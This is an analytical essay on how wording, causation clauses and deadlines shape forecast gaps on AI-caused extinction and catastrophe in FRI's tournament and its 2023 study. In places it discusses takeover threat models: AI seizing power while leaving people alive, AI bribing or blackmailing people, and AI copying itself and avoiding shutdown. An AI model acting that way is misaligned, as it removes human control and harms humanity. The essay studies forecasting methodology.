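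FRI measured well-being using the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. It took the median country's score as the world's score. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7. The well-being outcomes are much milder than an existential catastrophe. They require no deaths, and the question sets no minimum duration, so a terrible decade followed by a recovery could count.

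| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI (sum of three medians) | 15.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4/10, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4/10, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of the six (separate forecast) | 35% | 7.6% |

The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to both kinds of misery. On misuse, their median was above the forecasts of at least three quarters of the concerned group. The concerned group's higher probability of extinction, which leaves less for other outcomes, explains very little of this gap. Among futures in which AI doesn't cause extinction, the concerned group's 2% for misuse rises to about 2.4%, still well below the skeptics' 4%.

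These two outcomes account for nearly all of the apparent convergence. Subtracting their medians from the totals leaves 32% for the concerned group and 1.1% for the skeptics. The ratio gap is then 29, close to the 32 for the death of 60% of humanity. Subtracting only the misuse outcome would raise the cluster's ratio gap from 4.6 to about 9. Medians don't add up exactly (the concerned group's six medians sum to 23.5%, not 35%), but the difference between 4.6 and 29 is too large to come from rounding.

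So the skeptics' 7.6% and the concerned group's 35% refer to largely different futures. Most of the skeptics' total comes from scenarios in which people are alive but miserable, while most of the concerned group's comes from scenarios in which they are dead. A forecaster from each group could agree on a 10% chance of something terrible and still want governments to prepare for different things.

The groups also differed on the survey's good and ordinary futures. The concerned group gave a median of 38% to a future with widely used, powerful AI and well-being above 8, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics. For well-being between 4 and 8, which includes the present level, the concerned group gave 10% and the skeptics 25.5%. The skeptics also gave 20.4% to people developing powerful AI but not deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned group thus tended to expect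 either very good or very bad outcomes from AI, while the skeptics gave more weight to outcomes in between.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

When FRI published the study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he found its focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading, because he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. His probabilities were otherwise similar to those of the concerned group.

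Greenblatt's ratio makes a large difference. Suppose someone puts extremely bad outcomes at 25% and extinction at 5%, while a skeptic puts both at 0.1%. The first person's forecast is 250 times the skeptic's on the broader question and 50 times the skeptic's on extinction. FRI wanted people with forecasts above 10% for its concerned group, so it might not have recruited this person if it had asked only about extinction.

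The most worried member of the concerned group similarly lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% during the study, after giving more thought to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. For example, the AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might keep humans alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant now put about 10% on a takeover without extinction. Together the two forecasts still come to about 65%, so the participant may have been just as worried about AI taking over as before.

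Jhrosenberg replied to Greenblatt that the study's main outcome was existential catastrophe, not extinction, and repeated the definition, which includes two kinds of collapse. The reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. If AI systems seized all power but left a billion people with a working economy of their own, the result would not count as extinction or as either kind of collapse.

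The definition is also unclear about some takeovers. Suppose AI systems run the world's economy and leave 10 million people in a reserve forever. The population is above 1 million, so the answer depends on world output. If the AI systems' production counts, output is far above $1 trillion and the question resolves no. If only human production counts, the question resolves yes unless the people in the reserve produce an average of at least $100,000 each per year. For a separate question about economic growth, FRI excluded production by AI that humans don't control, but its notes on existential catastrophe include no such rule. Two forecasters who both expect this takeover could therefore give opposite answers.

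FRI's wording added to the confusion. Rosenberg and colleagues write "extinction" in several places where they report forecasts of existential catastrophe. According to the notes to the outcome survey, extinction has the same definition as in the main question, but that question lists extinction as only one of three ways an existential catastrophe could happen.

The study did include a question about AI taking charge, but participants answered with a year instead of a probability. They said when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and had at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

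Greenblatt asked whether this included people who rely on AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, people who gradually turn themselves into AIs, or people who carefully choose AI successors that share their values. Someone might welcome all three, and some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

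Greenblatt suggested a further condition to separate bad takeovers from good ones. A takeover would meet it if nobody intended the AI systems in control to be humanity's successors, or if the people who chose them would later think it would have been much better to have kept control or chosen better-aligned systems. He regretted having to use such complicated wording. Rosenberg welcomed such details for future questions.

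The answers about displacement suggest the missing cases could be important. The median concerned participant expected AI to be in charge by 2045, but the group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20% to 25%, and its medians for widespread misery added another 3%. Many of these participants must therefore have expected futures in which AI runs the world without causing any of the disasters the study asked about. Some of those futures may be good, while others may involve a permanent loss of control that the participants would consider terrible.

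The well-being score doesn't distinguish between the two. If AI systems had permanently taken all power but kept people healthy and entertained, people might rate their lives at 9 out of 10, and the survey would class this with the best futures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and collapse, and notes that it need not begin with a sudden disaster. FRI's 2023 probability questions extended the definition from extinction to mass death and misery, but none covered loss of control by itself.

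### Other surveys and the 0.38% figure

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts included loss of control in a question about extinction. It asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

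This question is wider than the XPT's extinction question because it includes disempowerment and has no end date. Yet its median answer was only two percentage points above the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100. The gap may be small because different people answered the two questions, and the XPT's experts were probably more worried about AI than the average researcher. If the same people had answered both, the small gap would suggest that most of them saw little danger of disempowerment without extinction.

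Who answers can affect an estimate more than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median among researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The main reason is probably that people who are worried about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers. The question also had a few changes, including an added parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

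Many such estimates are reported as "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for instance, introduces p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but its footnote quotes a broader definition that covers any existentially catastrophic outcome. It cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 50%. That is more than 130 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition, because nobody asked the superforecasters about a takeover that leaves most people alive.

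FRI itself has used the 0.38% figure too broadly. One question in the 2023 study was whether the median XPT superforecaster, if surveyed again in 2030, would put "AI X-risk" by 2100 at 5% or more. A note gave 0.38% as the group's XPT forecast of "X-risk", but that forecast was only for extinction. If FRI repeats the survey in 2030 with a broader definition of existential risk, the median could rise even if no superforecaster has become more worried about AI.

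## When deaths count as caused by AI

The XPT's forecasters may have disagreed about whether AI is the cause when terrorists kill people with a virus that AI helped them design. Question writers can settle such cases with a causation clause, the part of the resolution criteria that defines how AI and the deaths must be connected.

A strict definition would count only deaths that an AI system causes itself, for instance by launching missiles. A looser one would count any disaster that would not have happened without AI, whoever carried it out. The loosest would count every disaster that AI made more likely or deadlier.

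### The wording in 2022 and 2023

Forecasters in the XPT estimated how likely it was that AI "will cause" extinction, a wording quoted by Hadshar, who links to the full rules. The word "cause" alone fits all three kinds of clause, since people may say that a death was caused by the person who fired the gun or by the shop that sold it without a licence.

For the 2023 study, FRI defined causation by necessity. AI causes an existential catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel believes that the catastrophe "would not have occurred without post-2022 developments of AI technology" (Rosenberg et al.). The AI doesn't have to act on its own or kill anyone directly. The panel would consist of researchers employed by Open Philanthropy at the time, half working on global health and well-being and half on long-run risks to humanity. Even if all the long-run risk researchers blamed AI, more than three fifths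 of the global health researchers would have to agree.

The 80% is the share of panelists who must agree, regardless of how sure each one is. If every panelist thought it 60% likely that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, the answer would presumably be yes. If three quarters were certain of this and the rest disagreed, the answer would be no.

A necessity test, which counts deaths only if they wouldn't have happened without AI, can leave out deaths that an AI directly causes. If an AI system started a nuclear war an hour before generals would have started it themselves, the panel could rule that AI didn't cause the catastrophe, because it would have happened anyway.

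The test can also cover too much. By 2090, AI may have changed politics so much that no war that year would have happened the same way without it. One panelist might blame AI for any such war, while another might say that a world without AI would have had a similar one. FRI did specify that if all humans chose to become digital entities, this would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though biological humans would disappear, perhaps because of AI.

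Disasters that AI only makes more likely are even harder to classify. Suppose AI raises the chance of a nuclear war from 2% to 3%. If a war then breaks out and nothing reveals AI's part in it, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without AI. Panelists would probably decide that AI did not cause the deaths, and they would decide the same about every such war, so AI's third of the risk would never be counted. If AI had raised the chance from 1% to 3% instead, they would probably attribute every such war to AI, even though a third of the risk existed without it.

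*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI study that asked experts which events would change their minds about AI, used another wording. It counted a fall in the population below 5,000 only if AI was "a proximate cause". In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to the harm to be held responsible for it, and a deliberate crime by someone else can break the connection. The word "a" allows for several such causes.

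Some of the older estimates that Hadshar lists beside the XPT's use a stricter definition of catastrophe caused by AI. Ord's 10% was for existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, so it excludes catastrophes caused by terrorists using an obedient AI. Fodor's estimate for the same outcome and the same date, 2120, is 0.0005%. Ord's figure is 20,000 times as high, so sharing a narrow definition doesn't guarantee that forecasters will agree.

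### A pandemic, a war and a famine

The table applies these wordings to three invented disasters. Each happens before 2100 and kills enough people to meet the question's threshold. The last column gives the most natural reading of the XPT question's wording.

| Disaster | "Would not have occurred without" AI (2023 study) | AI "a proximate cause" (*Conditional Trees*) | AI "will cause" (XPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
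| Terrorists release a virus that AI helped them design | Yes, if they could not have made one as deadly without AI | Doubtful, because the terrorists chose to kill | Open to dispute |
| Generals launch missiles after an AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening | Yes, if an older system would not have made the mistake | Probably | Probably, though some would blame the generals |
| AI systems that run power grids, shipping and farms fail together, and people starve | Yes, unless the systems they replaced would have failed too | Yes | Yes |

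Under the 2023 test, whether AI caused the pandemic depends on the terrorists' skill. AI was necessary if they were amateurs who could not have made the virus alone, but not if they were experienced virologists whom it only saved a few weeks, because the pandemic would have happened anyway. FRI explained the point in notes to a different question, about whether AI would cause large and growing numbers of deaths by 2030. A terrorist's bioweapon would count there if AI had made it much more dangerous than anything the terrorist could otherwise have obtained. Drones with AI in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without the technology.

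The false alarm raises the same issue, since older warning systems have also produced false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty judged the report false. The panel would have to decide whether the older technology would also have failed on the day of the AI's false alarm, and whether the generals would have gone to war anyway.

The famine is the easiest case, because nobody chooses to kill and no human decision comes between the failure and the deaths. Under the 2023 test, the question could still resolve no if, for example, a solar storm caused the failure and would have destroyed any other electronics too. It could also resolve no if the systems ran on AI that already existed in 2022.

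Two forecasters are most likely to interpret the XPT question differently when considering an AI-assisted pandemic. Under the 2023 test, they would more often interpret the rule the same way and differ only on the facts.

### What the forecasters wrote

In their teams' rationales, some XPT forecasters included indirect routes from AI to catastrophe. One team, quoted by Hadshar, attributed part of the danger to the use of limited AI systems in war, in work with pathogens, and in critical systems such as energy and the food supply. Another argued that militaries would rely on AI they didn't fully understand when making strategic plans, so the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war was increasing. Both teams apparently thought that AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to.

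A third team wrote that swarms of small AI drones could kill all the civilians in an area, but that thermobaric weapons, which are powerful conventional explosives, could do the same without AI. FRI later reasoned similarly about drones in Ukraine. One team argued that a catastrophe would probably require artificial general intelligence, not the kind of AI that existed in 2022. It may have read the question more narrowly than the team that wrote about limited systems, or it may have thought that limited systems could not kill enough people.

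None of these passages discusses what "cause" means. They show that forecasters had different disasters in mind, but not that any of them disagreed about whether the same disaster would count as caused by AI.

Another question in the 2023 study provides better evidence of such disagreement. FRI asked whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics who gave high forecasts thought the answer could be yes without any misalignment. One of them, Ash, could imagine AI meeting the conditions in "an underwhelming way" and didn't know how the judges would decide. If forecasters could read a question with detailed criteria this way, some probably had similar doubts about the word "cause".

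### Deaths that count twice

An AI-assisted pandemic could count towards two XPT questions. The question about engineered pathogens required a pathogen to be the cause of death, whoever or whatever had designed it, and the same deaths could also count as caused by AI. Similarly, a war that starts with a false alarm from an AI system could appear in a forecaster's answers on both AI and nuclear weapons.

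Because of overlaps like these, the separate risks can add up to more than the total. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of a pandemic from an AI-designed virus, a 2% chance of some other AI catastrophe, and a 1% chance of a pandemic from a virus that people engineer without AI. The forecaster's answers would be 3% for AI and 2% for engineered pathogens. These add up to 5%, but the chance of a catastrophe is only about 4%.

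FRI asked about the total separately, so the superforecasters' medians allow a check. The sums below are calculated from the figures in Hadshar.

| By 2100 | AI | Nuclear | Pathogens | Outside human control | Sum | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 7.98% | 9.05% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% | 0.004% | 0.47% | 1% |

The separate risks add up to less than the total, and for extinction to less than half of it. Heavy double counting would make the sum exceed the total, but a smaller sum doesn't rule out some overlap. The total also includes other dangers, such as technologies that nobody has invented yet, and the pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament, which not everyone answered.

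The medians for separate dangers can also add up to less than the median total. If three forecasters each gave a 3% chance to a different danger and zero to the others, the median for every danger would be zero, although each forecaster's total would be 3%.

Double counting alone would not create a gap between experts and superforecasters, but a gap would appear if the experts attributed AI-assisted pandemics and wars to AI while the superforecasters counted them only under pathogens and nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' other answers put a rough limit on this effect. If they had attributed to AI all the extinction risk they estimated from nuclear war and engineered pathogens, their AI figure would have risen from 0.38% to 0.46%. The AI experts' 3% would still have been more than six times as high. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from all causes was 1%, a third of the experts'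 figure for AI alone.

How deaths are attributed could matter more for catastrophe than for extinction. Counting all nuclear and engineered-pandemic risk as AI risk would raise the superforecasters' estimate of AI catastrophe from 2.13% to 6.93% and narrow the gap between the two groups from a factor of 5.6 to 1.7. But AI would have to be behind every nuclear war and engineered pandemic the superforecasters foresaw, which is hard to believe because both dangers exist without AI.

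The superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than the specialists for nuclear war and engineered pathogens. If the superforecasters had merely attributed deaths from AI to other causes, their probabilities for those causes should have been relatively high. So differences in how the two groups classified deaths can't be the main reason for the XPT's gap on extinction, though they may account for some of the gap on catastrophe.

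### Human misuse and AI's own goals

The 2023 study's survey of outcomes shows more directly how the gap depends on the kind of cause, because participants forecast each of its three pathways to extinction separately. The gaps below are calculated from the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

| How AI causes extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio gap | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
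| Humans intentionally use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 | 0.47 |
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 | 11.98 |
| AI causes it without anyone's intent | 3% | 0.01% | 300 | 2.99 |

The gap, measured as a ratio, is far smaller for human misuse than for AI acting on its own goals. The skeptics' medians are so low that rounding affects the ratios. FRI reports 17.86, 800 and 300, presumably because it divided the medians before rounding them. With only eleven skeptics, a few different answers could also have changed the ratios a good deal, but hardly enough to make 17 and 600 equal.

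The groups' estimates for misuse are also much closer in percentage points. Misuse makes up only 0.5 points of the concerned group's 15.5% total for the three pathways, but half of the skeptics' 0.06% total. The concerned group mostly feared an AI that wants to kill people or doesn't care whether they die, while the skeptics thought that if AI did wipe out humanity, people were at least as likely as not to have intended it.

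A causation clause therefore changes the gap by including or excluding pathways. If a question counted only extinction that an AI intends, the medians would give 12% and 0.02%, a ratio of 600. Adding unintended extinction would give 15% and 0.03%, a ratio of 500. Adding misuse as well would give 15.5% and 0.06%, a ratio of about 260. These sums are rough because medians don't add exactly. With FRI's unrounded ratios, the ratio would fall from 800 to about 290.

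A broad clause reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates, mainly because counting misuse doubles the skeptics' figure and hardly changes the concerned group's. But it widens the gap in percentage points, from about 12 to 15.4. A narrow clause isolates what the groups disagree about most, whether AI systems will have goals that lead them to kill everyone. The 2023 study's main question already had a fairly broad clause, so a version without misuse would probably have produced a ratio even larger than 167. The groups disagree whichever clause is used, because even on misuse the concerned group's median was 17 times the skeptics'.

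These pathways don't exactly match the clause in the main question. They require "powerful AI", which FRI defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If terrorists wiped out humanity with the help of a weaker AI, the main question could resolve yes, but the disaster would fit none of the three pathways. The survey also told participants to assume that nothing other than AI causes extinction. A participant who blamed the terrorists rather than the AI might therefore have left out this scenario.

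Some disasters could also fit either pathway. Quentin, one of the concerned participants, suggested that an AI might bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or that a government might misuse an AI and then lose control of it. In the first case, the AI intends the harm, even though people carry it out. The second could count as misuse or as AI acting on its own, depending on when the harm occurs. If skeptics tended to call such disasters misuse and concerned participants tended to blame the AI, the table would exaggerate how differently they see the two pathways, but each group's total for extinction would not change.

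Counting misuse probably raises estimates more when the death threshold is lower, because a pandemic or war that people start with AI's help is much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone. The survey doesn't measure how much more, because it combined human misuse and AI's own actions in a single outcome in which the population is halved.

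## How the deadline changes the gap

The XPT's forecasters estimated each risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, using the same death toll and wording about cause for each deadline. As the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100, the ratio between the groups' medians falls from 35 to 5.6 for catastrophe and from 200 to 7.9 for extinction.

In percentage points, the gap grows over the same dates, from 0.34 to 9.87 for catastrophe and from 0.02 to 2.62 for extinction. A forecast for 2100 includes the risk before 2050, so both groups' medians rise with the later deadline. The gap in points grows as long as the more worried group adds more risk than the less worried one.

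### The threshold matters most before 2050

Most of the gap over extinction by 2100 was already present in the forecasts of catastrophe, compared with only about half of the gap for 2050. The table is calculated from the medians in Hadshar.

| By | Ratio gap, catastrophe | Ratio gap, extinction | Share of extinction gap present at catastrophe (log scale) | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe: superforecasters | Experts |
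|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 | 200 | 67% | 1% | 6% |
| 2050 | 6.8 | 37 | 53% | 4% | 22% |
| 2100 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 84% | 18% | 25% |

Subtracting the medians for 2050 from those for 2100 gives a rough estimate of the risk each group saw in the second half of the century. For the superforecasters, this comes to 1.4% for catastrophe and 0.35% for extinction. For the experts, it comes to 7% and 1.9%, about five times as high for both outcomes. The implied chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction is 25% for the superforecasters and 27% for the experts. For the two decades before 2050, the same calculation puts that chance at 4% for the superforecasters and 23% for the experts.

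So the groups seem to have disagreed about whether an early AI catastrophe would kill everyone, but not about whether a later one would. Perhaps the superforecasters thought that an AI able to reach people in the Sahara or on small islands would not exist before 2050, while the experts thought it might. The estimate is rough because the difference between two medians may not match any individual's forecast, and because a catastrophe in 2049 could lead to extinction in 2051.

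The experts placed 37% of their extinction risk for the century before the end of 2050, compared with only 8% for the superforecasters. If FRI had published only the 2050 forecasts, the ratio between the two groups' estimates would have been almost five times as large as the ratio for 2100, even though the same people made both forecasts on the same day.

### Ratios of tiny probabilities

The largest ratios are the least reliable. Among the 16 superforecasters and five experts who best predicted other people's forecasts, the ratio gap for extinction is 3 by 2030, 40 by 2050 and 2.7 by 2100. For catastrophe, it is 30, 1.1 and 1.6 for the same years. Neither gap shrinks steadily as the deadline moves later, and with only five experts, the expert median is one person's answer.

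One skeptic in the 2023 study raised a forecast of existential catastrophe from one in a hundred million to one in a million. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptic described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and admitted that the last revision had little logic behind it. The same change in a group's median would cut the ratio gap by a factor of a hundred and leave the point gap almost unchanged.

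The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If no AI catastrophe has happened by then, the result will hardly favor either group. The experts' probability of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters', but the experts still gave a 99.65% chance that none would happen by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%.

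### The same risk at different times

Forecasts for several dates can help show whether two people disagree about the size of a risk or only about its timing, which forecasts for a single date can't show. Suppose Ana and Ben both think AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing human extinction. Ana expects most of the danger before the end of this century, and Ben expects most of it in the next. Carl agrees with Ana about the timing but thinks the total risk is only 1%.

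| Extinction by | Ana | Ben | Carl | Ana / Ben | Ana / Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 50 | 10 |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 25 | 10 |
| 2100 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 0.95% | 3.8 | 10 |
| 2200 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 1.1 | 10 |

With a 2050 deadline, Ben looks more skeptical than Carl, although he thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as Carl does. The ratio of Ana's estimate to Ben's falls as the deadline gets later and is close to 1 by 2200. The ratio of Ana's estimate to Carl's stays at 10, because they disagree about the size of the risk, not its timing. The gap in percentage points is less useful for telling the two kinds of disagreement apart, because it grows in both cases up to 2100.

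In the XPT, the ratio for extinction falls from 200 to 7.9, which resembles Ana and Ben. The ratio for catastrophe barely changes between 2050 and 2100, which looks more like Ana and Carl. If timing explained the whole gap, the superforecasters would also have to see more risk than the experts at some later date, as Ben does after 2100. They still saw only about a fifth as much risk as the experts in the second half of this century.

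### How much depends on when AGI arrives

One source of disagreement about timing is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. According to Hadshar, the XPT's teams argued about two main points, one of which was whether advanced AI would come before the deadline. Forecasters with low estimates wrote that AGI would need new breakthroughs and that earlier predictions of its arrival had failed. Those with high estimates replied that progress had recently been faster than predicted.

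In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed was 20.5%, rising to 74.8% by 2100. Only five AI experts answered, and their medians were 46% and 87%. The experts' figure is 2.2 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and 1.2 times for 2100, compared with 37 and 7.9 times for extinction. If extinction requires AGI, the difference over when AGI arrives accounts for about a fifth of the extinction gap for 2050 on a logarithmic scale, and less than a tenth for 2100.

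After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The first row below gives the median tournament forecasts of the participants who answered this later survey.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio gap | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
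| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio gap only from 8.9 to 6. Also extending the deadline by a century reduces it to 2.3, because the superforecasters' median triples while the experts' hardly rises. The superforecasters therefore put about two thirds of their estimated extinction risk after 2100, at least thirty years after the assumed arrival of AGI. They seem to have expected a longer delay between AGI and any extinction than the experts did, and this matters more for the gap than the date of AGI.

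However, the later survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. The answers for 2100, 1% and 6%, match the medians that the tournament's superforecasters and experts across all fields gave for extinction from any cause, without assuming AGI. Some of the rise from 0.225% to 1% may therefore reflect a broader question rather than greater fear of AGI. Similarly, part of the superforecasters' additional risk by 2200 could come from wars or pandemics that don't involve AI.

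### The next thousand years

The 2023 study extended much further into the future. Its participants estimated how likely AI was to cause any of the cluster of bad outcomes, from extinction to widespread misery, in each of three periods up to 3023. The rates per century in the last two columns are the medians Rosenberg and colleagues reported, divided by the length of each period in centuries.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned, per century | Skeptics, per century |
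|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 45% | 10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% | 4% | 3% |

The skeptics' estimate is four times the concerned group's for the next century and twenty times for the eight centuries after it. A disagreement about timing should make the two groups' estimates cross in this way. The XPT's forecasts did not cross by 2100.

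The figures for the whole thousand years come from a separate question about the chance that none of the outcomes would happen. The concerned group's median was 60% and the skeptics' was 70%, which implies a 40% and a 30% chance of at least one outcome, a gap of ten percentage points. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics, so the gap almost disappears. The two methods can give different results because medians need not add up, and because the wording allowed a bad outcome in more than one period. A forecaster who expected AI to make people miserable in the 2080s and again in the 2150s could count both in the sum, but they would count only once in the separate question.

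Rosenberg and colleagues write that the skeptics spread their probability "more evenly" over the thousand years. Their forecasts are more even than those of the concerned group, which put about 90% of its total before 2100, but they are still far from even. At a constant rate, the risk would have been about 3% before 2100, 4% between 2100 and 2200, and 33% after that. The skeptics instead put about half of their total into the first 177 years. Their risk per century peaks between 2100 and 2200 and then falls by about four fifths. So, like the concerned group, the skeptics seem to expect a dangerous period followed by a safer one, but they expect the dangerous period to come later, last longer and carry less risk.

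### Does agreement over a thousand years mean anything?

In its newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours highlighted the finding that even skeptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" within a thousand years. The finding shows that few of the skeptics thought AI was harmless. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But a reader who knows the XPT's definition of catastrophe may take the 30% for a chance of mass death. It also includes outcomes in which nobody dies early, and those made up most of the skeptics' total before 2100. FRI did not split the later periods by outcome, so the skeptics' 12% and 20% could be mostly misery, mostly extinction or anything in between.

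FRI also changed both the outcome and the deadline when it moved from its main question to this one. Widening the outcome from existential catastrophe to the whole cluster reduced the ratio gap for 2100 from 167 to 4.6, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it further, to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the wider outcome removes about 70% of the original gap and the longer period about 24%. The longer period might have a larger effect if the outcome had stayed the same, but the study has no thousand-year forecast of existential catastrophe.

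We also have little reason to trust anyone's forecast for the year 3000. Most research on human forecasting covers events up to two years away. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still did better than simple extrapolation on some types of question, though much worse than they did over shorter periods. A thousand years is forty times as long. Gus thought such long-term forecasts were very unreliable, and other participants expressed similar doubts. People who know almost nothing about a period may settle on similar middling numbers without sharing any view of what will happen in it.

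Even if both groups were right, their agreement would matter little for decisions today. Someone who sees a 35% chance of disaster before 2100 has reason to want action now, while someone who puts most of the danger after 2100 could reasonably leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more about AI.

### Powerful AI without AI in charge

The skeptics and the concerned group gave similar chances of "powerful AI" (better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains) by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But the skeptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world was 2450, compared with the concerned group's 2045. Three skeptics answered "Never". With so few answers, some of them without a date, the skeptics' median might well have been a century or two earlier or later, but it was unlikely to have been close to 2045.

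The skeptics gave several reasons why centuries might pass between the arrival of powerful AI and a world run by AI. The last few percent of tasks might be important and very hard to automate, as happened with self-driving cars. The physical skills an AI would need to take control of mines, factories and land might lag behind its mental ones. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. One skeptic, James, said he would see the risk quite differently for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought superintelligent AI would arrive later than the experts expected, then need time to become misaligned, and then take a long time to kill everyone.

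The concerned participants expected these delays to be short. They argued that once AI could do the work of human researchers, it would speed up AI research because it would work faster and cost less. They also thought an AI could act through people and computer systems without waiting for better robots.

These forecasts show that the arrival of powerful AI can't explain the study's main gap. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, the concerned group's final forecast of 20% implies a chance of about 23% once such AI exists, and the skeptics' 0.12% implies about 0.13%. The ratio between the groups is still about 170. They disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives, including how long it takes.

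The skeptics thought the risk would be greatest between 2100 and 2200, long before the median skeptic expected AI to be in charge. Much of the danger they had in mind must therefore come from AI that people still control, or that at least does not rule the world. So their view is not simply the concerned group's view delayed by four centuries, which would put hardly any risk before 2200 and most of it after 2450.

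### AGI timelines in 2026

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. Between 20 April and 11 May, FRI surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

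For this question, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Combined with the 20% chance that it doesn't and the experts' 75th percentile of 2065, that date implies that the experts think AGI is more likely than not by the late 2050s.

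The superforecasters also expected AI to reach a nearer milestone by 2028, succeeding at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters who had also answered in 2025 raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives, implies a 40% chance by 2047. The XPT's superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050. The two forecasts come from different people answering different questions, so the increase from 20.5% to 40% is only a rough guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that experts' answers vary substantially with the framing of the question and that nobody has a track record of predicting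 AGI. Still, the three-year difference between 2047 and 2050 is very small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles.

The near-agreement makes late AGI a poor explanation for any low probability that a superforecaster now gives to extinction by 2100, because someone who expects AGI in 2047 leaves more than fifty years for it to cause a catastrophe before the deadline. It doesn't prove that superforecasters now expect AGI as early as the people who worry most about extinction do. The panel's experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI experts or the concerned participants of 2023, who may well expect AGI much earlier than 2050.

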